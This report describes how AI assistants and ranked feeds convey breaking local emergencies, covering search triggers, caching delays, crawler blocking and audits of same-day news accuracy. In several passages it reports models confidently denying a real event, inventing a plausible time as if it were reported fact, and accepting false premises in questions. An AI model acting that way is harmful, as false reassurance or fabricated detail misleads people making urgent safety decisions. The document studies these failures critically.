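# AI assistants and ranked feeds on breaking local emergencies

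## How people learn of a local emergency

A local emergency is an event that threatens or disrupts life in a limited area, such as a power cut, a spreading house fire, a flash flood or a petrol shortage. People have long learned of such events from their own senses, neighbours, sirens, official messages, and local radio, television and newspapers. Many now also use ranked feeds and AI assistants. A ranked feed is a stream of posts that software orders by predicted interest instead of by time, as on Facebook or TikTok. An AI assistant answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. It may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or the AI summary at the top of a search page.

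### A power cut, minute by minute

In an invented but ordinary case, a falling branch brings down a power line at 18:40 on a winter evening, and forty houses on Mill Lane lose electricity.

During a power cut, people at home see that their lights are off. If they look outside and see that the street lamps are off too, they can rule out a blown fuse. Direct observation is immediate and works without a phone signal, but people can see only about as far as the end of the street, and they cannot tell what caused the power cut or when the fault will be repaired.

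At 18:43 one resident writes to the street's group chat and another asks in the town's Facebook group who else has lost power. Within minutes, replies from Mill Lane and two streets beyond it give residents a rough idea of the area affected, which nobody has published. One reply also spreads a false rumour of an explosion at the substation. These messages are peer-to-peer warnings, meaning reports of danger, outage or shortage that residents pass to each other and that no authority has issued.

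Meanwhile, phone calls and signals from electronic meters reach the utility's control room, where staff match them to a stretch of line. At 18:58 a shaded area appears on the company's outage map. At 19:10 the company posts a notice with a cause and an estimated repair time, and at 19:40 a local news site rewrites the notice. There is probably never an official alert, since most power cuts don't endanger enough people to justify one. An official alert is a warning that an authority issues through phone alerts, sirens, broadcast, weather radio or its own site. One would be more likely if the live line had landed in dry grass on a windy night.

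A woman two streets away opens Facebook at 18:50. The feed may show her the 18:43 post at the top of her screen then, or not until breakfast, hours after the power has returned. A man at work across town has a father on Mill Lane who depends on an electric oxygen machine, and at 18:50 he asks an assistant whether the power is out there. No web page mentions the fault yet, so the assistant's search may find last winter's outage, an outage on a different Mill Lane in another county, or nothing. An answer that there are no reported outages would match what is on the web, but the power on his father's street is out. The most useful answer at 18:50 would be that nothing is confirmed yet, along with the utility's fault number and a suggestion to ring home.

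### How far each channel reaches

People still get local news in general most widely from each other. *Local News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2026) reports a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of US adults said they often or sometimes get local news from other residents, such as family, friends and neighbours. The share was 65% for local television stations, 52% for local radio, and 40% for local government agencies or officials. It was also 52% for online groups, such as community Facebook groups or the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, up from 38% in 2018. These groups partly overlap with word of mouth, because a warning posted in one still comes from a neighbour, but software may now decide who sees it and when.

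Official alerts can reach nearly everyone when the authority has time to prepare. After the Met Office, Britain's weather service, issued a red warning for extreme heat one June, follow-up surveys found that 96% of people in the affected area knew of it and that 97% of those took some action, according to the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International. Heat is close to the best case, though, because it covers whole regions and forecasters can see it coming days ahead, whereas the branch on Mill Lane came without warning.

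Residents sometimes set up their own information channels. After a 7.1-magnitude earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, in late July 2026, a woman who had fled to an evacuation centre used generative AI on her phone to make an online information board for those affected (Jiji Press, *Generative AI Aiding Quake Relief in Kumamoto*, 2026). Fake videos of the disaster, apparently also made with AI, were spreading on social media at about the same time.

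### What an assistant does, and what a feed does

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that predicts text. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model is good at guessing the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge collection of writing. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Darren Linvill, a media researcher at Clemson University, told the Los Angeles Times in *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren’t helping* (2025) that a chatbot is "just a prediction algorithm" and not an arbiter of truth. Further training has made current models far better at reasoning than Linvill's description suggests, but it doesn't help them with an event they have no information about.

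Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing, so the data can't cover a power cut happening tonight. Anything an assistant correctly says about the power cut has to come from the user's question or from retrieval, the search step that finds web pages or posts to answer from. The software first decides whether the question needs a live search. If it does, the software turns the question into search terms, fetches some results, and gives their text to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from that material. There is always some delay, called retrieval lag, between a fact's first publication and the moment an assistant can use it.

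The quality of an assistant's answer about a recent event depends mostly on the pages it draws on. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI) of six chatbots on same-day news, traced most wrong answers to a search that found the wrong page or no suitable page. When the chatbots had the right article, they nearly always answered correctly. The questions came from BBC reporting, which search systems index well. The researchers expect that results might be worse for less prominent outlets, and a small town's newspaper or a utility's outage page is far less prominent than the BBC.

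A ranked feed selects from posts that other people have already made. The software estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each post, then sorts the posts by a score based on those estimates. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, with the newest first. The difference matters a good deal when a post is useful for only twenty minutes.

### Why a local emergency is harder than national news

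Hundreds of newsrooms cover a national election, so a search that misses one report will find another, but a fault on Mill Lane may have only one web page, and none for the first quarter of an hour. Larger disasters in thinly covered places have the same problem. On the night of March 24, 2023, a tornado killed 17 people in Rolling Fork, a small town in Mississippi. The nearest city with an over-the-air news station was Jackson, 85 miles away. *Study explores social media's role in tornado disaster communication* (Gayman, 2026) describes how the media researchers Cory Armstrong and Matthew Van Dyke tracked posts about the tornado on X, formerly Twitter, from two weeks before it until July. Weather information was most common before the tornado and in the 48 hours after it. Posts of news coverage peaked only in the recovery period that followed, which Armstrong attributed to the town's distance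 from Jackson. Emergency staff they interviewed also complained of weak broadband and of audiences scattered over many outlets. An assistant that looks for established news reports would have found little that night.

The facts also go out of date quickly. During the July 2025 floods in central Texas, people on X asked Grok, the site's built-in assistant, mostly about who was to blame, but its answers also included death tolls. One answer quoted by the Los Angeles Times gave 24 dead and a later one gave more than 43. Within the week the toll had reached at least 120. Both early figures may have been correct when Grok gave them, but an answer is only as current as its sources, and a reader who sees it an hour later, perhaps as a screenshot, can't easily tell how old those sources are. For someone trying to get out, an outdated evacuation boundary or road closure could do much more harm than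 an outdated death toll.

Information about a local emergency depends on the reader's exact location, which is rarely true of national news. Many towns share street names, and official instructions can change at a boundary that residents wouldn't notice. In 2016, one California county issued a "voluntary evacuation" and an adjacent county issued a "mandatory evacuation" for the same wildfire, according to Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, so a correct answer for one house was wrong for another across the county line.

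Emergencies differ most, though, in the harm that errors can do, which depends on whether the error is a false alarm or false reassurance. A false alarm is a report of a danger, outage or shortage that does not exist. False reassurance is an answer saying that there is no danger, or that it has passed, when it is present. False alarms do harm people. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a US Department of Homeland Security study of a 2017 flood in California, in which an inaccurate map on Twitter set off an unnecessary mass evacuation. The people who left lost time and money and took some risk on the roads.

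Understating a danger can do far more harm than overstating it. Weeks after a large wildfire in late 2017, heavy rain threatened the burned hills above Montecito, California. The county told people in its voluntary evacuation zone to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left immediately, but Grist reports that many took the notice as optional, and the mudslide killed 23 people. This was not strictly false reassurance, because the county never told residents they were safe, but it suggests how much harm too mild a warning can do.

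Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *A* the harm from a false alarm and *R* the harm from false reassurance. Warning people causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and telling them there is no danger causes an average harm of *p* × *R*. Warning is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If false reassurance is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. An assistant that gave the more likely answer would say "no danger" at any probability below 50%, and would be wrong to do so between about 5% and 50%.

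This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect people's response to the next warning. Some Montecito residents didn't want to evacuate for a second time in a month, which Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, calls "warning fatigue". The balance can shift further against warning when the report is of a shortage, because a false report that petrol is running out may send enough drivers to the pumps to make it true. For a fire or a flood, the threshold for warning is still well below 50%, but it isn't zero, because people would soon stop listening to a system that warned of everything.

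### How many people use assistants and feeds

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* reports Pew Research Center findings that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, that about a quarter of adults use them daily, and that searching for information is the most common purpose. Even more adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) puts the share at 60% overall and 72% among those aged 18 to 29, based on the February survey of 5,119 adults behind its *Americans and AI* (2026).

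Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, found that 7% of people across its survey countries used them for news each week, and 15% of those under 25. The Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the overall figure had risen to 10%, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 35% use them to get the latest news and 42% to ask follow-up questions.

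Growth in the use of chatbots for news has been uneven. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) records a doubling in South Korea and Greece and no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Two other polls are only weak evidence of a doubling in the United States, because different pollsters asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* put the share who got news from chatbots often or sometimes at 9% in 2025, and Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) put it at 19% the following July. The Reuters Institute's yearly series is the better guide to the trend.

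For the first time, more people get news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organisations' own sites and apps (51%), the Reuters Institute found across 48 countries and territories. In the United States, 59% of adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). Facebook is the largest source, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there. Nextdoor, the service most closely tied to users' neighbourhoods, reaches only 8%, but 45% of its users now regularly get news on it, up from 33% a year earlier.

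None of these surveys asked about emergencies. The closest question, in Pew's December 2025 survey, was where people turn first when a news event breaks (St. Aubin, 2026, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*).

| First source when news breaks | All US adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred news organisation | 36% | 14% | 59% |
| Search engine | 28% | 41% | 15% |
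| Social media | 19% | 31% | 6% |
| Friends, family or acquaintances | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| AI chatbot | 1% | 2% | under 1% |

In 2018, 54% turned first to a news organisation, though the list of possible answers was different then. The 1% for chatbots probably understates the role of AI, because people who go to a search engine may get an AI summary there, as St. Aubin points out. How often that happens with fresh events is uncertain. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches its summaries off for certain news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. It is unclear whether Google's software would treat a question about the lights on Mill Lane as breaking news.

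Breaking news is also an imperfect proxy for a local emergency, in which people often need to know what to do next. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a conference talk by the researcher Shupei Yuan on this point. People may learn of a disaster from an official alert and still be unsure how to act, with little time to decide. They may well then turn to an assistant, but a survey of where people first heard of the disaster would not count that use.

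## How an assistant finds fresh information and where delay enters

When the man at work asks at 18:50 about his father's power, the assistant answers within seconds. It can pick up old information or miss information at any step from deciding to search to writing the answer, and the answer rarely shows which step failed.

### Deciding whether to search

The search trigger is the assistant's automatic decision to search the web or answer from its training, based on the question and the conversation around it. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also start a search from a menu. Anthropic likewise lets its assistant, Claude, decide. Searches cost money and slow the answer down, so companies have a reason not to run one every time. If the assistant skips a search it needed,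 its answer can be months or years out of date.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when models choose to search. They used 200 questions drawn from two days of news in November 2025, too recent for the models to have learned, and 200 on general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but it answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

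The wording of the question also mattered. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1, adding points when a search led to a correct answer and subtracting them for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without. Asking "Is the power out on Mill Lane?" without adding "right now" is therefore probably riskier, though the study didn't include questions of this kind.

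Other tests also found that assistants usually search when they need to, but not always. *Look It Up* (2025) reports searches on 87.5–93.9% of questions that required one. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured search rates from 81% for Google's AI search to 98% for ChatGPT and 100% for Grok and Perplexity. However, they had removed overly localised questions, which matter most for local emergencies.

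Searching on every question would remove this source of error but add another. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer and worse at declining to answer those that have none. At 18:50 the web has no answer about Mill Lane, so a search gives the model only unrelated pages.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

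Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported this for the Associated Press in a story stamped 8:35 am Eastern time. A little before 9 am, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free, default versions of the three chatbots because most people use those, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

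ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity also rejected the question's premise and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". Claude balked at first, then searched and corrected itself, while Gemini got the news right.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued similarly that language models are stuck at the time of their training and that companies patch the resulting errors one by one.

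*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review, disputed that the knowledge cutoff was the limiting factor. If it were, the Tow Center argued, ChatGPT would give outdated answers consistently. But when the center's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the software had more likely failed to start a search on 3 January. The Tow Center called this a product defect, since the companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data.

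The companies' accounts fit that explanation. OpenAI's marketing describes ChatGPT as choosing whether to search based on what the user asks. A Perplexity spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this meant the system devoted less computing to the question, which could leave the answer based on old data.

The Tow Center is probably right about ChatGPT, but its second test doesn't prove it. Far more reports were online by 5 January, so the change could also have happened because ChatGPT searched on 3 January and found too little. That is less likely because Claude and Gemini found the news that morning, and ChatGPT gave Marcus a correct answer a couple of hours later. Marcus suspected that OpenAI had fixed the problem by hand. If so, that kind of fix would be little help on Mill Lane, because a company is unlikely to notice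 a wrong answer about forty houses.

The knowledge cutoff explains why the model didn't know about the raid, and the missing search explains why it didn't find out. The question, at least as Slashdot reports it, contained no time cue. It also described something that would have seemed very improbable to a model trained on older news. A house fire or a burst pipe is more ordinary, so a model has less reason to reject it as absurd, but it may also have less reason to search.

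### Turning the question into a query

If the software does search, it combines the question with what it has about the user's location and past chats to produce one or more short search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on a type of cancer drug, and ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". A year is precise enough for drug research, but a query about a power cut that included only the street and the year would match last month's fault as well as tonight's.

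The location can be wrong too. ChatGPT estimates the user's general area from their internet address and gets a more precise location only if the user turns on device sharing, which is off by default. When local results show the wrong area, OpenAI advises users to name their city, neighbourhood or postal code. The man at work should name his father's area even if he turns on device sharing, because his phone would give the location of his office.

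### Finding pages in the index

The query then goes to a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages. Search companies build it with crawlers, programs that visit pages and record their text. The index returns a ranked list of pages, usually with titles, addresses and short extracts. If no crawler has visited the utility's page since the branch fell, the index can't supply the new notice. An assistant may also depend on another company's index. For example, OpenAI may send ChatGPT's queries for business and university customers to Microsoft's Bing.

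Liu and colleagues measured how long new material takes to reach answers by publishing articles about an invented concept on public platforms that AI search services already cited often. Eight of the ten services they tested cited the articles within seven days, after delays of 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate test, the researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to post about another invented topic, and one service cited a post within an hour. But no service cited posts on a self-hosted WordPress site within a week, even after the researchers had published 40 of them.

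These delays are probably longer than they would be in a real emergency, because nobody else was writing about the invented topics. They are certainly longer than for major news sites, since the chatbots in the Stanford audit answered most questions about BBC stories correctly within about a day of publication. The delay for the website of a parish council or a small water company falls somewhere between those for the BBC and a new WordPress site, but nobody has measured where.

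Some assistants don't check the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode in which ChatGPT uses only indexed and stored pages. Some regulated workplaces have this mode on by default. OpenAI doesn't guarantee when any particular page will be refreshed, and it says that new and rarely visited pages, among others, may be missing or out of date. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its search tool for developers also uses a stored snapshot by default. Staff using such a system may not realise that it can't check tonight's road closures.

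### Publishers that block crawlers

Publishers partly decide what the index contains. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it wants to keep off its site. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training, so a newspaper can block the training crawler and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. If it blocks the search crawler, ChatGPT won't use its pages in search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a plain link. OpenAI's systems can take about 24 hours to register a change to the file, so a local paper that lifted its block on the morning of a flood might be missing from search answers until the next day.

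Even if a publisher blocks the search crawler, an assistant may still be able to open a page whose address it already has. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when a user's question prompts the visit. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran their own websites and logged every request from the software of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind Grok. In their logs, only Anthropic's software requested robots.txt before opening pages. Requests from xAI carried the names of ordinary web browsers, which makes them hard for a publisher to recognise and block.

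A publisher's policy can affect how often assistants cite it. The BBC, for example, restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work without permission. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Stanford audit, found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers think the gap probably reflects compliance with the BBC's restrictions as much as the quality of each company's search.

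GPT-5 still answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because other outlets carried the same facts. If a town's only newspaper blocks the crawler, the assistant may have no other report of a local fault to find. Suzgun and colleagues also found that failed searches clustered on very local details, including incidents in single villages.

Large publishers have been better placed to get licensing deals, which give AI companies permission to use their work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, it named partners including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Condé Nast, the Financial Times, Hearst, Le Monde and News Corp. A few of these groups own local papers, but most small publishers have no such deal. They can let crawlers read their sites without payment, or block them and disappear from some answers.

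Assistants can't reach much of what residents write because it is behind a login. OpenAI says its index may lack pages that require one. If the town's Facebook group is private, ChatGPT's search can't find the replies in which residents mapped the power cut within minutes.

### Choosing and reading pages

The model chooses pages to open from the list of results, or it answers from the short extracts alone. OpenAI treats searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and the model can stop after searching. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) records cases where models searched and then answered without opening any page. An extract may omit the time of a notice or the list of affected streets, or come from an older version of the page.

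Assistants' citations tend to be concentrated on a small group of websites. Liu and colleagues found that each service's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. This may protect users from some unreliable pages, but it also makes answers less likely to include a notice from a utility's rarely cited website.

An assistant can open the right page and still be unable to read some of it. Chen and colleagues placed secret codes in different parts of their test pages and asked the assistants to repeat them. None of the three companies' software could read text that depended on JavaScript, the code that runs in a web browser after a page loads. Utilities usually draw their outage maps with JavaScript, so an assistant could open the map of Mill Lane at 18:58 and get none of its information. OpenAI's software also rejected documents in XML, a format that official alert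 feeds commonly use.

### Stored copies and the final answer

After the software opens a page, it may keep a copy, called a cached copy, and reuse it for later questions, which saves time and reduces the load on websites. Chen and colleagues tested how long the copies last by changing a page and asking about it again. OpenAI's software began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old version for a day or more. The companies also share copies between users, so when the man at work asks about the outage page at 18:50, he could get the copy saved when a neighbour asked at 18:45.

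The researchers found similar delays on public websites. For about three days, they asked the assistants every 45 minutes for numbers that only rise, such as the count of blocks in a cryptocurrency's ledger. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Websites can attach an instruction that limits how long others may reuse a copy of a page, but this made almost no difference to the delays, so a utility can't rely on it to keep answers fresh.

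These figures come mostly from the versions companies sell to software developers, and the researchers gave the exact address of each page, which ordinary users seldom do. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT and Claude also reused one user's copy of a page for another user. Grok did so in some trials, and Gemini didn't.

A copy's age matters more when the page changes quickly. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates that fast-changing pages have a half-life of three hours, meaning half of them change within that time. If changes occur at a steady rate, a copy of such a page has an 89% chance of still being current after half an hour, but only an 8% chance after eleven hours. For real-time pages, the estimated half-life is 30 seconds. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only 72 questions and the first repeat visit came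 about an hour later. Still, an outage map is probably closer to this group than to the fast-changing pages.

An assistant may also store an error and keep treating a website as broken after it recovers. This can happen with utility websites, which sometimes crash when thousands of customers visit at once. After Chen and colleagues repaired pages that had returned errors, Anthropic's software didn't try them again during a test of up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's software waited about 25 minutes before trying again, and 70% of its answers after that still quoted the error. Assistants can also keep using pages that are no longer online. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven of eight chatbots that relied on the Google, Bing or Brave crawlers still returned material from websites that had been offline for a week.

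The model can also use old material instead of new when it writes the answer. Chen and colleagues found that after OpenAI's software had downloaded an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. The answers also don't show when the page was copied, so a user can't tell whether a notice is from ten minutes ago or from yesterday.

### Adding up the delay for a burst water main

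The delay between an event and the moment an assistant can use a report of it is roughly

*D* = *P* + *I* + *C*

where *P* is the time until somebody publishes the fact, *I* is the time until a crawler visits the page and adds it to the index, and *C* is the further wait until an old cached copy expires. Retrieval lag is *I* + *C*, because it starts only at publication. *C* is shorter than the full age of the old copy, since part of that age had already passed when the new fact appeared. The sum also assumes that the software runs a search and chooses the right page.

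Suppose a water main bursts at 07:10. At 07:45 the water company adds the burst to its list of current incidents and publishes a separate notice. The list is an old page already in the index, but the assistant saved a copy at 07:40, when another customer asked about it, so that copy doesn't include the burst. The local newspaper publishes an article at 08:40. The times are invented, but the two cache lifetimes are close to those Chen and colleagues measured.

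| Page | *P* (minutes) | *I* (minutes) | *C* (minutes) | Total (minutes) | First usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident list, copies last 30 minutes | 35 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 08:10 |
| Incident list, copies last 24 hours | 35 | 0 | 1,435 | 1,470 | 07:40 next day |
| Company's new notice | 35 | 90 | 0 | 125 | 09:15 |
| Newspaper article | 90 | 20 | 0 | 110 | 09:00 |

The assistant needs only one of these pages, so it can report the burst as soon as the first becomes available to it. With 30-minute copies, that is 08:10. With 24-hour copies, it has to wait for the newspaper article at 09:00, or for the company's notice at 09:15 if the newspaper blocks its crawler. By then, a resident who turned on a dry tap at 07:11 has known about the problem for about one to two hours.

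Each new fact is subject to its own delay. If the assistant stores the company's notice at 09:20 and the company adds a warning to boil tap water at 09:30, the stored copy will still describe the burst correctly but won't include the warning. The assistant could use that copy to answer someone who asks whether the water is safe until 09:50 if copies last 30 minutes, or until 09:20 the next morning if they last a day.

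## How accurate assistants are on events reported the same day

Researchers can measure how often these delays and gaps lead to wrong answers by asking assistants about an event on the day a news outlet reports it. The Stanford audit is the most thorough test of this kind. The best assistants did better than the confusion over Maduro's capture might suggest, but the questions were much easier than a question about Mill Lane would be.

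### The Stanford audit

From 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 articles each day from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model wrote 25 questions per service per day from those articles, 2,100 in total. A typical question asked for a figure, place or time from the story and offered five possible answers. The researchers put every question to six models with web search on, usually within 24 hours of publication.

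Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini (69.0%). At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash would get about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. This is a large improvement on a few years ago. In RealTimeQA, an earlier test of current-events questions, the best systems with search scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. Its questions came from weekly news quizzes, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

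The researchers also repeated the US & Canada questions with search switched off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models could often guess correctly about stories they had never seen.

Multiple-choice options make guessing much easier, and people asking about a real event don't supply any, so on 6 April the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without options. Across 850 matched pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without. The drop ranged from about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the models' ranking did not change. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but it may still be too high because each question gave the date and described the event precisely.

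Three language models graded the open answers, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. They marked "I could not find..." as wrong, which makes sense in a test where every question has a published answer. In an emergency, though, a person who gets no answer will probably look elsewhere, while a person who gets a wrong one may not. The 29–30% of open answers marked wrong include both non-answers and incorrect answers.

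### What went wrong in the wrong answers

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 multiple-choice errors into eight types.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but garbled its final choice |
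| Inference override | 8.2% | The model put its own reasoning or prior beliefs ahead of the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model mixed up dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model dropped a word that mattered, such as "proposed" |

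Three language models sorted the errors by type and all agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the smaller shares are rough. The two largest types together make up 71.5% of the errors, so some mislabelling wouldn't change the main finding that most errors began with the search.

Source divergence is the harder type for a user to spot, because the answer matches a real page. One question was how many residents of Ksar el-Kebir, Morocco, the authorities had evacuated after floods. The BBC's Arabic service reported about 180,000. GPT-5 answered 50,000 and cited two articles that gave that number, which was probably an earlier count. The researchers suspect that old information caused more errors than the 1.8% in the table, because many such cases were counted as source divergence.

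A model can also fill a gap with a plausible guess. During a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, a councillor waited until after 17:00 for news of his wife. When asked what time he learned that she was safe, Gemini 3 Pro added the length of the lockdown to the time the shooting started and answered 15:30. A reader could easily mistake this guess for a reported fact, and a similar guess about when a road reopens could send someone towards a flood.

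### Hindi and local stories

All six models did worst on Hindi, averaging 79.3% accuracy against 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. The models understood the language well enough, but their searches often returned English pages on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 found an industry site and answered 10%.

The gap may be smaller for people in India, because the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also carried more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the models did worse on those topics in every language. Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic and still found a gap, so they think language and indexing explain most of it.

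For emergencies, assistants' weakness on local and transport stories matters at least as much as the language gap, because a power cut or a closed road is usually both local and practical. Failed searches also tend to cluster on village-level detail. Together, these patterns suggest that even an English speaker asking about a small town should expect lower accuracy than the 91.3% average for the US & Canada questions.

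### Questions that contain a mistake

People in a hurry get details wrong, so their questions can contain a false premise, such as "When will the boil-water notice end?" from someone whose street never had one. To test how assistants handle these mistakes, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 US & Canada questions and added a sixth option for cases where none of the others could be right. They wrote one question as if Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84, when it was his father who had died, and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave a name without mentioning that the son was alive.

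| Model | Accuracy in the main audit | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude usually noticed the false premise but often chose a wrong option anyway. Grok noticed fewer false premises but scored highest, because its searches often found the facts. Noticing a false premise probably matters more to someone in an emergency than the final score reflects, since an answer that questions the premise gives them a reason to check it.

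The test was in English and covered four days, and a language model had written the mistakes to be subtle and plausible, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday questions. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive. But a question that names Mill Lane when the fault is on Mill Road contains this sort of mistake, and a model that looks for evidence to fit the question may well describe the wrong fault.

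### Citations and accuracy

The researchers told the models to cite their sources, and most answers did. The share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. A link lets a reader check an answer, but its presence is little evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5 had the second-highest share of answers with links and the fifth-best accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share and the third-best accuracy. Across the six models, the correlation between this share and accuracy was weak (0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

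English Wikipedia was the most-cited site overall, and even on the Hindi questions it was cited more often than any Hindi news outlet. Wikipedia can be a reasonable source for a large disaster after a few hours, but it won't have an article about a power cut affecting forty houses.

### From BBC stories to a small town's water notice

The BBC is an easy source to test with because, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, search systems index it well. Every question in the audit also had an answer that was already published. The audit did not measure what a model does in the first 15 minutes of a fault, before any page mentions it.

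A simple formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the search finds a page with the answer, *s* the chance of a correct answer when it does, and *g* the chance of a correct answer when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then

*A* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *g*

On the US & Canada questions, Grok 4 scored 96.9% with search and about 51% without it. Suppose it answers 99% of questions correctly when search succeeds, which is a guess, and about 51% when search fails. Search must then have succeeded about 96% of the time.

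Suppose a water company posts a notice for a small town, and an assistant's search finds it only half the time (*q* = 0.5). Accuracy on a multiple-choice question would still be about 75%, because the assistant would guess correctly after half of the failed searches (*g* = 0.5). On an open question about which streets have no water, a guess would almost never be right, so accuracy would be about 50%. Nobody has measured *q* for such notices, and it may be higher or lower than one half. But the high scores in the audit depend on both *q* and *g* being high, and both may be low for a question about a town's water supply.

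### Why other audits report different error rates

Other organisations have published error rates from 24% to 40%, sometimes for the same brands of assistant. Much of the variation comes from how they chose questions and what they counted as a failure.

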